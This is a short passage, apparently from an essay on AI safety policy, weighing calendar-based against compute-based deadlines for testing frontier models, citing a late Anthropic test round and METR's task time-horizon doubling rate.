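A testing deadline set by date is easier to check than one set by growth in effective compute. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it could hardly have measured a fourfold rise in effective compute that precisely. But a fixed interval covers more progress as AI improves faster. With METR's time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete grows about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six.
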